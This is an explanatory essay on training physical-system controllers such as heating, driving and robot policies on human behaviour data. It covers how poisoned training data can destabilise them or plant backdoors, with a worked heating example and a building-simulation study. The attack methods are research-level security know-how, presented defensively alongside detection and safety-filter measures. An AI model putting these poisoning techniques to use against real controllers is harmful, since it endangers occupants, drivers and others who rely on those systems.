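# Training control systems on human behaviour, and how poisoned data can make them unsafe

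## Physical systems, learned controllers and poisoned data

A cyber-physical system is a physical process that computers measure and steer. Cars, robot arms, power grids, insulin pumps and heating systems are examples. Cardenas (2021) recounts in *Cyber-Physical Systems Security* that Helen Gill of the US National Science Foundation coined the term in 2006 so that researchers could study industries such as water, transport and energy together. These systems differ from most software because they rely on feedback. Lee and Seshia, in *Introduction to Embedded Systems*, describe loops in which the physical process and the computation affect each other. Timing also matters more than in most software, because a brake command that arrives late is wrong, not just slow.

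### The thermostat and the closed loop

A household heating system with a thermostat has all the parts of a control system. A sensor measures the room temperature. The controller, which is the rule or program that turns measurements into commands, compares the reading with the chosen temperature. The actuator, a furnace, carries out the command. In an example from Pearson's textbook chapter *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, it is 50°F outside and the setting goes up from 55°F to 65°F at 6 a.m. The furnace runs until the room is slightly warmer than 65°F, stops, and starts again when the room has cooled to slightly below 65°F. This is a closed loop, because the controller's actions change the measurements it receives next. A heater on a timer is open-loop, because it runs for a set time regardless of the room temperature.

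The same chapter quantifies the difference using a simplified cruise control set to 65 mph. On a 1% slope, the car loses 5 mph without feedback from the speedometer, an error of 7.69%, and feedback reduces the error to 0.0769%. But if the correction is badly chosen, feedback enlarges the deviation it was meant to remove, and the loop then responds to the larger deviation in the same way. This is why a public-address system squeals when the microphone picks up its own loudspeaker.

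### Three ways to obtain a controller

The traditional design method starts from physics. An engineer writes differential equations for how the house gains and loses heat, estimates the unknown constants from an experiment, and derives a controller with provable properties. The most important is stability, which means that a disturbance dies away instead of growing.

Modelling a large system is hard, and a newer approach, direct data-driven control, skips the model and computes the controller from recordings of past commands and their effects. Building controllers from collected data is now standard where the dynamics are unknown, according to *Anomaly Score Preserving Data Poisoning Attacks on Data-Driven Controller Design* (2026). But skipping the modelling step also removes a natural place to notice that the data are inconsistent, as Digge, Vanelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data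 Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis*.

Machine learning produces a policy, a controller that maps what the system observes to an action. In imitation learning, the policy copies demonstrations, which are recordings of a person doing the task. The simplest version, behaviour cloning, trains the policy to predict the person's action at each recorded moment. Reinforcement learning instead trains the policy by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as possible. Training can draw on people's demonstrations, their ratings, or a human model, which describes what occupants or other drivers do. Even some thermostats now have a motion detector and learn what temperature to aim for from a household's comings and goings.

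### What counts as poisoning

Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data so that the resulting model serves the attacker. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US standards agency's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, distinguishes poisoning from evasion, where the attacker gives a finished model a deceptive input. Altering a stop sign so that a car's vision software mistakes it for a speed limit sign is evasion, because the training data is unchanged.

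Sensor tampering also happens while the system is running. Pearson's chapter tells of a new worker at a nitroglycerin factory who had orders to keep a reading below 300 degrees. A supervisor found the worker holding the thermometer under a cold tap while the batch overheated. Cardenas describes a slower attack, in which false readings with errors too small for the fault detector to flag eventually drive the plant into a dangerous state. Removing the thermometer from the water corrects the reading, but a poisoned controller can respond wrongly even to accurate readings, and will keep doing so until somebody repairs or replaces it.

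If a model keeps learning in service, an attack on its inputs can also poison its training data. Operators of industrial plants often retrain their attack detectors on fresh operating data because the normal signals drift, so a false reading sent today may be a training example next month. In *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019) analyse an attacker who alters data as they arrive, watches the model change, and adapts the next alteration. They consider this potentially more severe than poisoning a fixed dataset once.

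### General damage, targeted errors and backdoors

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, sorts poisoning attacks by the attacker's goal. Indiscriminate poisoning makes the model worse on everything. Targeted poisoning causes errors only on particular cases. Backdoor poisoning teaches the model a fault that stays hidden until a particular input, the trigger, appears. These categories come mostly from image classification, but they also apply to control. A poisoned driving policy might steer badly on every road, misjudge one junction, or brake hard whenever the car ahead carries a certain sticker.

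General damage to a controller can make the system it controls unstable. Digge and colleagues study linear systems whose sensors record the full state. They prove that an attacker can rewrite the stored measurements so that any linear feedback controller that would stabilise the system described by the false data destabilises the real one. The attacker doesn't need to know the system's equations or the designer's method. This is a mathematical result supported by simulations, and real plants are rarely so simple, but it means we can't assume that serious harm requires inside knowledge of the physics.

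Vassilev and colleagues note that monitoring a model's standard performance figures usually reveals general damage. Those figures can miss a backdoor, because developers test a model by holding back some clean data, running the model on it and counting the errors. This measures clean performance, which is how well the model does when no trigger is present. If a developer tests the policy with the sticker backdoor on 10,000 recorded journeys and no car in any of them carries the sticker, the policy can pass all 10,000. The attack success rate, which is the share of attacked trials in which the system does what the attacker wanted, would expose the backdoor, but nobody can measure it without knowing or guessing the trigger.

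The first backdoor poisoning attack, BadNets, dates from 2017. Its inventors added a small patch to some training images and changed those images' labels, and the classifier learned to associate the patch with the false label. Such a rule is hard to find by looking inside the model, because a rule to brake for a sticker has the same form as a rule to brake for a red light. Vassilev and colleagues report a finding that, without further assumptions about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a feature that occurs naturally in the data.

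A backdoor requires more of the attacker, who must gain access to the training data and later present the trigger. Presenting the trigger may be awkward with a website's image classifier, but an attacker targeting a car may only need to be on the same road.

### Who could alter the data

An insider with write access to the training records has the most freedom, since they may also know which checks the company runs. An outside labelling firm, or one of its employees, can change the labels on the data. A contributor to a shared dataset can add poisoned examples that strangers then download. Hernandez-Orallo, Martinez-Plumed and colleagues note in the encyclopedia entry *Data Poisoning* that modern training sets are often too large to vet properly. Outsourcing the whole training job is riskier still, because the contractor controls the model as well as the data.

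Someone who compromises a sensor, a network link or a storage server can falsify physical records without any contact with the development team. *Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data* (Shinohara, Sandberg and Johansson, 2026) considers the case where part of the recorded output is in unprotected storage and an attacker can change it at will. It proves that an operator then cannot detect the poisoning from the dataset alone and needs other information, such as protected records or fresh measurements.

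In the last route, a person who knows that a system is recording can deliberately behave in a misleading way, such as by driving oddly near a chosen landmark or running the heating at hours that suit somebody else's purpose. This requires no break-in, and access controls and tamper-proof storage cannot prevent it, because the data are authentic and accurately record what happened. The route exists only because the data describe people, who can choose what they do in front of a sensor.

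### Poisoning as a two-level problem

To compare attacks, researchers define a threat model, which describes what the attacker wants, knows and can change. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the training data and the learning method. This assumption is often unrealistic, but it gives defenders a worst case. A black-box attacker knows less and may have to develop the attack on a substitute dataset.

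Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, set out the attacker's task as one optimisation problem inside another:

- Outer problem: choose the poisoned data *P*, within the permitted limit, to maximise *W*(*C*, *θ\**).
- Inner problem: *θ\** is the value of *θ* that minimises *L*(*D* ∪ *P*, *θ*).

Here *D* is the honest training data, *θ* stands for the model's adjustable numbers, and *L* is the training error that the learner minimises. *W* is the attacker's score, measured on a set of clean data *C*. The attacker acts first, and the learner then trains on the data exactly as it was designed to. The attacker's aim determines the choice of *W*, which can score errors on all of *C* for general damage or only a few chosen cases for a targeted attack.

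For example, suppose a household ran its heating for 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 hours on five days with coldness 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 respectively. The learner fits a straight line to these records by least squares, which picks the line with the smallest total squared error. The attacker may change the hours on one day to any value from 0 to 5.

| Coldness | True hours | Altered record | Prediction from true record | Prediction from altered record |
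| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2 |

For each possible change, the attacker refits the line and checks its predictions against the true hours. The most damaging change lowers the coldest day from 5 hours to 0. This flattens the line, so the model prescribes two hours of heating whatever the weather, and the mean squared error against the true record rises from 0 to 3. Changing any other day raises the error to at most 1.92, which happens when the mildest day goes from 1 hour to 5. The altered coldest day does not stand out afterwards, because it lies two hours below the new line and the unaltered record for coldness 4 lies two hours above it.

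The poisoning rate is the share of the training data that the attacker has altered or added, so one altered record in five is a rate of 20%. Jagielski and colleagues say that earlier work rarely considered higher rates, because an attacker can usually control only a small part of the data. Their own attacks add false data points rather than altering real ones. In an experiment on warfarin, a blood-thinning drug, their strongest attack changed the model's recommended dose by an average of 93.49% for 75% of patients, and by 358.89% for a tenth of those patients, though no patient received these doses.

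The limit can be a penalty instead of a fixed count. Zhang and colleagues use a penalty that grows with the size of each alteration, so the attacker gains only when the damage outweighs it. *Anomaly Score Preserving Data Poisoning Attacks on Data-Driven Controller Design* argues that a proper assessment of the threat must consider how well an attack evades detection as well as the damage it does.

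### Why errors build up in a closed loop

Unlike an image classifier's mistakes, a policy's mistakes change the inputs it receives next. A car that drifts toward the kerb gets a view of the road that careful drivers seldom recorded. Its policy has had little training on such views, so its next action is more likely to be wrong too.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) gives the standard bound on a policy's mistakes. If a policy errs with probability *ε* in the situations the expert met, it can make as many as *T*²*ε* mistakes over *T* steps once it acts on its own. With an error rate of 1% over 100 steps, a classifier would make one mistake on average, while the policy could make up to 100, or one at every step.

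Errors can be worse when actions vary continuously, as steering angles and motor forces do. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that for some systems the error grows exponentially with the length of the task, even though the system is stable by itself and the expert is smooth and consistent. In their simulation of one such system, random commands and no commands both eventually outperformed every learned policy, because their errors did not accumulate. The result covers simple, smooth imitators. Policies that commit to several actions at a time were less affected, and demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations also limit the growth. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) traces the problem back to 1988.

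None of these results involves an attacker, but they mean that an attacker may need to introduce only a small error, which the control loop then enlarges. For example, a lane-keeping controller might be meant to halve the car's distance from the centre line at each correction. If poisoned data lead it to multiply that distance by 1.1 instead, an offset of 1 centimetre becomes 6.7 centimetres after 20 corrections and 1.17 metres after 50. Near the centre line, each correction is off by only a few millimetres, which testers using recorded data could easily mistake for noise. Letting the controller drive in a simulator or on a closed track would show the fault, provided the test runs long enough and, if there is a backdoor, happens to include the trigger. A safety filter, a separate check that overrides commands that would break a safety limit, has to catch the drift before the car leaves its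 lane.

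## Why controllers are trained on human behaviour

An engineer can write a lane-keeping rule by hand, which leaves no training data for an attacker to poison. It is much harder to write rules that predict what the driver in the next lane will do or describe how a hand opens a cupboard door. Developers therefore train controllers on recordings of people, who play four roles in the data.

People can be part of the process a controller steers. Someone who opens a window in January cools the room and makes the heating run longer, and a controller that has learned the household's habits can allow for this. A controller may also need to predict what a person will do next. A self-driving car approaching a junction has to estimate whether the cyclist ahead will turn or go straight.

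People also serve as demonstrators. *AIRoA MoMa* (Takanami, Khrapchenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes operators who steer robots from remote centres through jobs such as taking a bottle from a container and putting it on a shelf. The policy then learns to copy the movements. Finally, people act as judges. Test pilots rate an aircraft's handling from 1 (excellent) to 10 (the pilot will lose control during part of the task). On this scale, reproduced in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Manual Control II*, a rating of 4 or worse means the aircraft needs improvement.

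The same person can fill more than one role. A self-driving car records other drivers so that it can forecast what they will do. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), a report from the self-driving company Waymo, explores whether the car can also learn to drive better from those recordings. If it can, anyone on the road near the car is a potential demonstrator.

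### The crossover model

Engineers first studied people as part of the control process in aircraft and gun turrets. In 1930 the British researchers W. Crowley and Sylvia Skan wrote that the pilot's adaptability made a mathematical study of controlled flight almost impossible, because a pilot who had found a good way to fly one machine would change methods in another. During the Second World War the electrical engineer Arnold Tustin measured how gunners aimed a powered gun, hoping to find a roughly linear relation between the error they saw and the movement they made. *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior* (McRuer and Krendel, 1974) recounts this history and sets out the crossover model, the law that emerged from three decades of measurements.

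The model describes a trained person who watches an error on a display and moves a control to remove it:

*dm/dt* = *K* · *e*(*t* − *τ*)

Here *m* is the machine's output, such as an aircraft's bank angle, and *e* is the gap between the angle the pilot wants and the actual one. The delay *τ* is the time the pilot takes to see, decide and move. The gain *K* measures how strongly the pilot and the machine together correct an error. If *K* is 5 per second and *τ* is 0.2 seconds, an error of 1 degree makes the aircraft roll at 5 degrees per second, starting 0.2 seconds later. *K* is also the crossover frequency, in radians per second, which gives the model its name. The output closely follows changes in the target that are slower than this frequency, but feedback does little to help it follow faster ones.

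In the frequency notation that control engineers use, the same law is

*P*(*jω*) · *C*(*jω*) = *K* exp(−*jωτ*) / *jω*

where *P* describes the pilot, *C* the machine, *ω* the frequency and *j* the square root of −1. The law fixes only the product of *P* and *C*, and this deals with much of Crowley and Skan's objection. Pilots do change their methods with the machine, but they change them so that the combination stays roughly the same. In tests with a professional instructor pilot, McRuer and Krendel show what this means in practice. When the stick set the speed of the response, the pilot moved it in proportion to the error, about 0.14 seconds late. When the stick set the acceleration, the pilot had to react to how fast the error was changing, and the delay rose to 0.43 seconds. With one machine that drifted away by itself, the delay fell to 0.07 seconds.

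The model also predicts when a person will lose control. If *K* times *τ* is below about 0.37, errors die away without oscillating. Between 0.37 and 1.57 (π/2), the output oscillates around the target but settles. Above 1.57, the oscillations grow. The pilot with a gain of 5 and a delay of 0.2 seconds has a product of 1.0, which is safe. If a slow display adds 0.15 seconds, the product rises to 1.75 and the aircraft oscillates increasingly widely until the pilot corrects less strongly.

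A cautious pilot has this margin but tracks the target less accurately. For slowly moving targets, halving *K* quadruples the mean squared error. In the measurements that McRuer and Krendel report, operators compromised between margin and accuracy. With a control that set speed, they used a gain of 4.75 and had a delay of 0.18 seconds, which put them about 54% of the way to instability. With a control that set acceleration, they used a gain of 3.25 and had a delay of 0.33 seconds, which put them 68% of the way.

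This holds only for practised people who give their full attention to one unpredictable signal, and only for frequencies near the crossover. Even then, part of what the operator does looks like random noise, which McRuer and Krendel call the remnant. According to the MIT lecture, human modelling is notoriously problematic outside such tracking tasks, and the crossover model cannot represent an operator who changes strategy partway through.

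### From written rules to learned models

Later models assumed that the operator had a goal. In the optimal control model, a pilot minimises a weighted sum of squared effort and squared error, and the engineer adjusts the weights until the model fits the measurements. For road traffic, engineers wrote if-then rules for changing lanes and formulas such as the Intelligent Driver Model, which sets a car's acceleration from its speed and its distance to the car in front.

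Fixed rules can predict human behaviour badly. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system that tells pilots to climb or descend, and its designers assumed a standard reaction. Albaba and Yildiz (2019) report in *Modeling Cyber-Physical Human Systems via an Interplay Between Reinforcement Learning and Game Theory* that only 13% of actual pilot reactions matched that assumption. They argue that a realistic model should be probabilistic and should allow for people anticipating one another and making less than the best choice. In the approach they review, the researcher specifies what pilots or drivers want, then uses reinforcement learning to work out how they behave. One such model simulates 180 pilots at once, each making decisions.

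Waymo's model learns from recordings instead. It receives 5 seconds of traffic and learns to predict the next 11 seconds for up to eight road users, including the self-driving car. Nobody writes a rule for yielding or overtaking. An engineer could compare the two main numbers in McRuer's pilot model with published measurements, but a model like Waymo's predicts human behaviour based almost entirely on patterns in its training data. An attacker who changes that data can therefore alter far more of the model's behaviour.

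In 2013 Munir, Stankovic and colleagues, in *New Cyber Physical System Challenges for Human-in-the-Loop Control*, set out three challenges for feedback control that includes people:

- understanding the full range of ways in which people take part in control loops
- finding techniques to derive models of human behaviour
- fitting those models into the formal mathematics of feedback control, which they considered the most important.

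Researchers can now largely derive models of human behaviour, at least where recordings are plentiful, as they are for driving. They do not yet fully understand the range of human involvement. *Special section on Cyber-Physical & Human Systems (CPHS)*, the introduction to a set of journal papers, describes a new field whose problems engineers cannot solve without psychologists and other social scientists.

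The mathematical challenge has been only partly met. In *A Control Theoretical Adaptive Human Pilot Model*, Tohidi and Yildiz (2022) built a pilot model that adapts to an uncertain aircraft as the crossover model predicts a person would. They derived it from stability theory, tested it against experimental data, and proposed using it to analyse whether a human and a controller will be stable together. This is progress for one operator doing one task. For large neural networks, developers rely on testing. Baniodeh and colleagues judge their model by its prediction errors and its driving in simulation, and such tests can miss a hidden trigger.

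### The growth of human data

Developers record people because machines increasingly work among them and because many skills are hard to specify. Dyna Robotics (2026), a US company, says its robots already work in hotels, restaurants and laundromats. Takanami and colleagues say developers collect demonstrations for jobs like opening doors and loading appliances because such contact with objects is hard to script or plan.

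Recording has also become cheap, although the price depends on the method. Teleoperation, or controlling a robot remotely, is the most expensive because each hour occupies a robot and a trained operator. Takanami and colleagues used 56 Toyota robots at eight sites. Recording with a handheld gripper and camera requires no robot. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) relies mainly on such recordings, with only about 7,200 hours from the developers' own robots. First-person video requires only a camera worn on the head. Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026), at the chip company NVIDIA, used mostly this kind of recording in *EgoScale*. The cheapest option is to use existing video. Deng and Zhou (2026), in *HumanNet*, gathered much of their collection by searching video platforms and the web.

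| What was recorded | Hours | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Driving by human safety drivers | 447,000 | Baniodeh and colleagues |
| Robots under remote control | 80,809 | Takanami and colleagues |
| Work with handheld grippers | over 100,000 | *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* |
| First-person video | 20,854 | Zheng and colleagues |
| First-person and third-person video | 1,000,000 | Deng and Zhou |
| First-person video | over 1,000,000 | Dyna Robotics |

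For comparison, EPIC-KITCHENS-100, an earlier and widely used first-person collection, has about 100 hours of video. The hours in the table are not interchangeable, because a driving log includes the driver's path, while a web video contains no robot commands.

Demand for data on human behaviour is unlikely to fall soon. Baniodeh and colleagues found that their model's driving in simulation kept improving as they scaled up training. They also found that, for the same amount of computing, the best language model is about 50 times larger than the best driving model. They suspect driving models need more examples because unusual situations are rare in the logs, which may make collecting further data more important.

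### What a human model adds

Zheng and colleagues measured the benefit on a robot with two dexterous hands. They first trained a network to predict how people's wrists and fingers would move in the 20,854 hours of video. They adapted this human model to the robot with about 50 hours of matching human recordings and 4 hours of robot recordings, then trained it on demonstrations of each task. The five tasks included sorting cards and moving liquid with a syringe. Average success was 54% higher than for the same type of network without the earlier training. When they increased only the amount of human video, from 1,000 to 20,000 hours, the robot's average score rose.

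*Learning from Failure* (2026) gives a cleaner comparison because it also tests robot data as a substitute for human video. Robots succeeded in 52.0% of trials without human video, 85.3% with it, and 61.3% when a teleoperated robot dataset of the same scale replaced it. The human videos showed a wider range of objects and homes, which may explain the difference. *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) reports that success on four tasks rose with each increase in first-person recordings, from 0 to 7,831 hours, while the robot data stayed the same.

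Researchers have not settled how useful an hour of human video is. Deng and Zhou needed 1,000 hours of it to match 100 hours of robot recordings, and they measured prediction error rather than completed tasks. Dyna Robotics advertises a rise from 20% to between 80% and 90% on high-precision manufacturing tasks as it added human video, but the average across 14 tasks rose from 20% to 53%, according to the summary of the company's technical report in *ZEGO* (2026). That is still a large gain, and developers have a strong incentive to keep collecting human data even if some of it is unreliable.

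### Treating people as a disturbance

Some control engineers would avoid modelling people in detail. They treat human behaviour as an unknown influence with a known limit, and design a controller that works for anything within that limit. A heating engineer might assume that occupants, cooking and appliances add between 0 and 2 kilowatts of heat, and choose a controller that keeps the room comfortable throughout that range. This design doesn't depend on when the family eats. An attacker also has no record of the family's habits to falsify, unless the engineer uses such records to estimate the limit.

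The argument for training controllers on human behaviour is that people vary and change their behaviour in response to the controller. A household that finds its new heating too cool may buy an electric heater, and its old records then no longer describe its habits. More information does not necessarily make people more predictable. Protte, Fahr and Quevedo (2020), in *Behavioral Economics for Human-in-the-loop Control Systems Design*, asked people to decide how many rounds a surveillance drone should fly over each of ten road junctions. Many chose too many or too few, and immediate feedback on the results did not correct this. Some read a lucky streak as a sign that the next round would also succeed. Protte and colleagues criticise standard control models for obscuring the limits of human decision-making.

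Treating human behaviour as a bounded disturbance is often too pessimistic to be useful. A car that assumed every pedestrian might step into the road at any moment would have to drive very slowly through a city. Limits on behaviour also can't be used to teach a robot to fold a shirt or to find out which ride passengers prefer, so the approach is of little use where people demonstrate a task or judge the results. And people's adaptation can be regular enough to predict, as the crossover model shows. Limits are better used in a safety filter, which can brake for what pedestrians could plausibly do, whatever the learned model predicts.

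### Whether human data are easier to poison

There is little to check a record of human behaviour against. If a log shows an unheated room warming by 5°C on a freezing night, an engineer who knows the building can see that something is wrong, because the heat must have come from somewhere. But if an attacker changes the log to show that the occupant chose 17°C instead of 21°C, the false setting breaks no law of physics, and it could be explained by the occupant being away, ill, or trying to save money.

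Natural variety in the data makes the alteration even harder to spot. Developers want the data to include unusual behaviour because a system trained only on typical days will fail on other days, so they cannot delete everything that looks odd. Deng and Zhou deliberately keep their material varied. Zheng and colleagues accept noisy estimates of hand positions because the amount of video makes up for the errors. A filter for blurred or static footage will not catch a sharp, well-lit video of someone deliberately doing a job wrong.

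Bodies and vehicles obey physical limits, and developers already use some of these limits. Zheng and colleagues enforce joint limits when they convert human hand positions into robot ones. Deng and Zhou mark a clip as ready for robot training only if the recovered movement fits a standard humanoid skeleton to within 15 millimetres and more than 60% of the frames are usable. Takanami and colleagues screen for sudden jumps in joint position, unusual durations and corrupted video. They also record which robot and site produced each step of a task, so a developer who distrusts a site can remove all of its data.

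The crossover model suggests another test for fabricated data. A log may be fabricated if it shows a driver correcting for unexpected gusts of wind with no delay. The test would not work on an ordinary bend, because drivers can see it coming and anticipate it.

These checks mainly catch faults and crude forgeries. An operator who moves smoothly and takes the usual time will pass them even if the robot learns something harmful from the movement. The policy in *AIRoA MoMa* learned from 15,952 hours of selected recordings. One person could record 1% of that, about 160 hours, in four 40-hour weeks if every recording passed.

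The attacks by Digge and colleagues show that purely physical data are not safe either. Such data are safer than human data only if somebody knows the relevant physical law and checks the records against it.

The claim is strongest for choices, such as a preferred temperature or a decision to let another car merge, and weakest for movements, because forged movements have to be consistent with anatomy and mechanics. Ratings are choices too, though some have a measurable basis. Pilots tend to give poor ratings to aircraft that force them to react to how fast an error is changing, so a very high rating for such an aircraft should be checked. A passenger's opinion of whether a car braked comfortably is harder to dispute, and the simplest check is to ask several other passengers.

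## Heating an apartment from altered records

Engineers can compute a heating controller directly from records of airflow and temperature, so anyone who alters the records can change how the heating behaves. Russo, Molinari and Proutiere (2021), in *Data-Driven Control and Data-Poisoning attacks in Buildings*, tested this on a validated simulation of an apartment, built in the software IDA ICE. The apartment is in the KTH Live-In Lab, a residential building in Stockholm that researchers use as a testbed.

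### From records to a controller

The apartment's heat arrives with its ventilation air. The controller sets the airflow, from 0% to 100%, and receives a temperature reading every nine minutes. Instead of modelling the walls, windows and ducts, Russo and colleagues used Virtual Reference Feedback Tuning (VRFT), which turns records into a controller in four steps:

1. The engineer sends varied airflow commands to the apartment and records the temperatures that follow.
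2. The engineer specifies how the finished system should respond to a new target. Here the room should warm from 15°C to 21°C in about an hour.
3. For each recorded temperature, the method calculates the target that would have produced it if the system had already been responding as specified. The gap between this imaginary target and the recorded temperature is the virtual error.
4. The method adjusts the controller until its responses to the virtual errors match the recorded airflow commands as closely as possible.

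The last step is a least-squares fit, which chooses the settings *θ* that minimise the average of

(*u*ₜ − *K*_θ *e*ₜ)²

over all readings. Here *u*ₜ is the recorded airflow command at time *t*, *e*ₜ is the virtual error, and *K*_θ is the controller. Russo and colleagues used a PID controller, a standard type with three adjustable numbers. It responds to the present error, the accumulated past error and the rate at which the error is changing.

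As a simplified example, suppose the engineer wants the gap between the room and its target to halve at each reading. The record shows the room warming from 18°C to 19°C while the airflow was 60%. The imaginary target is then 20°C, because the gap shrinks from 2°C to 1°C. The controller learns to respond to an error of 2°C with 60% airflow. If an attacker changes the 19 to 18.5, the imaginary target drops to 19°C and the controller learns to use the same airflow for an error of 1°C, so a change of half a degree doubles the strength of its response. In a real dataset, one reading has far less influence, but an attacker can coordinate changes across all the readings.

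### Performance without an attack

The training data came from an empty apartment in winter, with weather data from a local station. Russo and colleagues sent the apartment's heating system random airflow commands centred on 50%. In a careful version of the experiment, the spread was small enough that nearly all commands fell between 0% and 100%. In a careless version, the spread was six times as large, as if the engineer had forgotten that airflow has limits. The simulator set any command outside the range to the nearest limit, so about 62% of the commands in this version became exactly 0% or 100%.

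They collected either 100 readings (15 hours) or 1,000 readings (150 hours), and repeated each of the four combinations 50 times. Each of the resulting 200 controllers then had to hold the apartment at 21°C for two simulated weeks. During the test, one simulated occupant came and went according to a set profile.

That occupant appeared only in testing, and the training records contain no human behaviour. The study therefore shows how poisoned physical data can affect a building with a person in it, but it does not test poisoned data about people.

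| Experiment | Readings | Average error | Controllers judged good |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Careful | 100 | 0.13°C | 100% |
| Careful | 1,000 | 0.12°C | 100% |
| Careless | 100 | 0.70°C | 84% |
| Careless | 1,000 | 0.08°C | 100% |

The error is the root-mean-square deviation from 21°C, averaged over the 50 runs. The average of 0.70°C overstates the typical error, because most of it comes from six of the 50 controllers, which missed the target by roughly 5°C.

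The last column is less reliable. Russo and colleagues chose their criterion for a good controller, which combines accuracy with small oscillations, after inspecting the results. The average controller from each of the two careful experiments would not meet the criterion as printed, although the paper rates every controller from those experiments as good.

With enough readings, the careless experiment produced the most accurate controllers, which surprised Russo and colleagues. A likely reason is that extreme commands change the temperature more and so reveal more about how the room responds.

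### The effect of small changes

Russo and Proutiere (2021) describe the attack in *Poisoning Attacks against Data-Driven Control Methods (Extended version)*, which they believed was the first analysis of data poisoning against data-driven control. The attack uses the two-level formulation described earlier. The attacker has the dataset and knows the response the engineer specified, but does not need a model of the building. They alter both the airflow commands and the temperatures so that the resulting controller fits the true records as badly as possible.

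A limit on the total change to each record, set as a fraction of the recorded signal's size, keeps the alterations small. In the one poisoned dataset that Russo and colleagues plot, the limits are 10% for airflow and 20% for temperature. These limits are tighter than they sound, because the data have already been filtered to remove constant levels and leave only the fluctuations. The 20% is therefore a fraction of the fluctuations in temperature, not of a level such as 21°C.

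Small changes to the records made the heating substantially worse. Controllers from the careless experiment worsened most. Those from the careful experiment also became significantly worse when they had learned from 1,000 readings, but less so when they had learned from 100. Russo and colleagues plot these results as averages over 50 runs and give no table, so the ranking is clearer than the exact size of each effect. The averages also don't show whether most controllers became somewhat worse or a few failed badly. In the careless experiment with 100 readings, a few failed badly even without an attack.

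Russo and colleagues do not explain why smaller datasets were more robust. Perhaps random errors tend to cancel out over a long record, while coordinated alterations do not. The attacker's limit was a fraction of the whole record, so a longer record also gave the attacker more readings to coordinate.

The result is a poor reason to collect less data, because some controllers built from 100 readings in a careless experiment failed without any attacker. But choosing a controller by its clean performance is risky. The most accurate controllers came from a careless experiment with a large dataset, and both careless design and larger datasets were associated with greater vulnerability. Russo and colleagues recommend designing the experiment well and securing the data.

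The study may understate what an attacker could do. Its algorithm finds a good attack but not necessarily the best one, and maximising the tuning error does not always do the most harm to the heating. Russo and colleagues note that the system may remain stable or be only slightly affected. But the attacker in the study can rewrite every command and temperature in the dataset, which requires considerable access.

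### Heating that learns the occupants' habits

A heating controller trained in an empty apartment can't learn when people will be at home. Heidari and Khovalyg (2023) point out in *DeepValve* that offices usually follow a fixed heating schedule and waste energy on vacant rooms. Their controller uses reinforcement learning to adapt the schedule to each office's pattern of use. *From Thermal Preference Prediction to Adaptive Thermal Intervention* (2026) goes further by combining wearable sensors with a personal comfort model, though its tests did not involve real heating equipment or a validated building simulation.

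*Improving Building Energy Efficiency with an Indoor Environmental World Model* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that forecasts occupancy and temperature together. The team built a simulator from office records of occupant counts, indoor and outdoor temperatures, and fan settings, then trained a prediction model on data from the simulator. The model forecasts how the office will change if the heating and cooling settings stay as they are, and the controller evaluates each possible adjustment to the settings against that forecast. In simulation, the controller used 11.2% less energy and caused 44.2% less discomfort than the best-performing alternatives.

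Each stage depends on the one before. If someone altered the occupant counts, the simulated office could fill and empty at the wrong times. The prediction model would learn the false pattern, and the controller would learn to prepare for it. Testing the controller in the same simulator might not reveal the problem, because the test would contain the same false pattern. Yang and colleagues do not study attacks, so it is unknown how much damage this would do.

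In *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025), Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues tested a learned controller for a month in an occupied house in Indiana. The controller first learned from historical records to imitate the existing one. Then, every midnight, it used recent readings to update its model of the house and the weights it gave to comfort and energy. The occupants chose a target of 18°C from midnight to 6 a.m. and 20°C otherwise. The controller used 20.9% less energy than a constant setting, though the 95% confidence interval was wide (2.6% to 38.3%). The occupants reported discomfort three times.

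Retraining every night shortens the delay between an attack and its effect, because false temperatures recorded on Tuesday can change the controller that runs on Wednesday.

Learning about occupants also gives an attacker new kinds of records to alter. The KTH controller needed only airflow and temperature data. *Data-driven estimation of design heating loads for HVAC equipment sizing* (2026) describes a programme in which households donate smart-thermostat records of temperature settings, manual overrides, occupancy schedules, indoor temperatures and equipment running times.

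Some controllers infer occupancy from other measurements. In *Generalizability of Learning-based Occupancy Detection in Residential Buildings (extended version)*, Farjadnia, Eshkofti and colleagues (2026) did this in the KTH testbed with real tenants. They trained three models on carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity readings from June 2022 to November 2024, taken every 30 seconds. The models correctly identified whether the apartment was occupied about 83% of the time.

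Carbon dioxide was the most important measurement for detecting occupancy, because people breathe it out and its level changes faster than temperature or humidity. Without it, the simplest model's accuracy fell from 84% to 71%, and another model always classified the apartment as occupied. A false carbon dioxide record could therefore cause more detection errors than a false humidity record. Those errors might also be hard to notice, because the detector is already wrong about one time in six.

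Records that falsely show an apartment as empty could teach a controller to leave it cold when somebody is home, and records that falsely show it as occupied could make the controller heat empty rooms. For a healthy adult in a mild winter, this might mean discomfort and a higher bill, but a cold home is dangerous for a frail person. A minimum temperature that the learned controller cannot override would prevent dangerous cold, but the controller could still waste energy by heating empty rooms.

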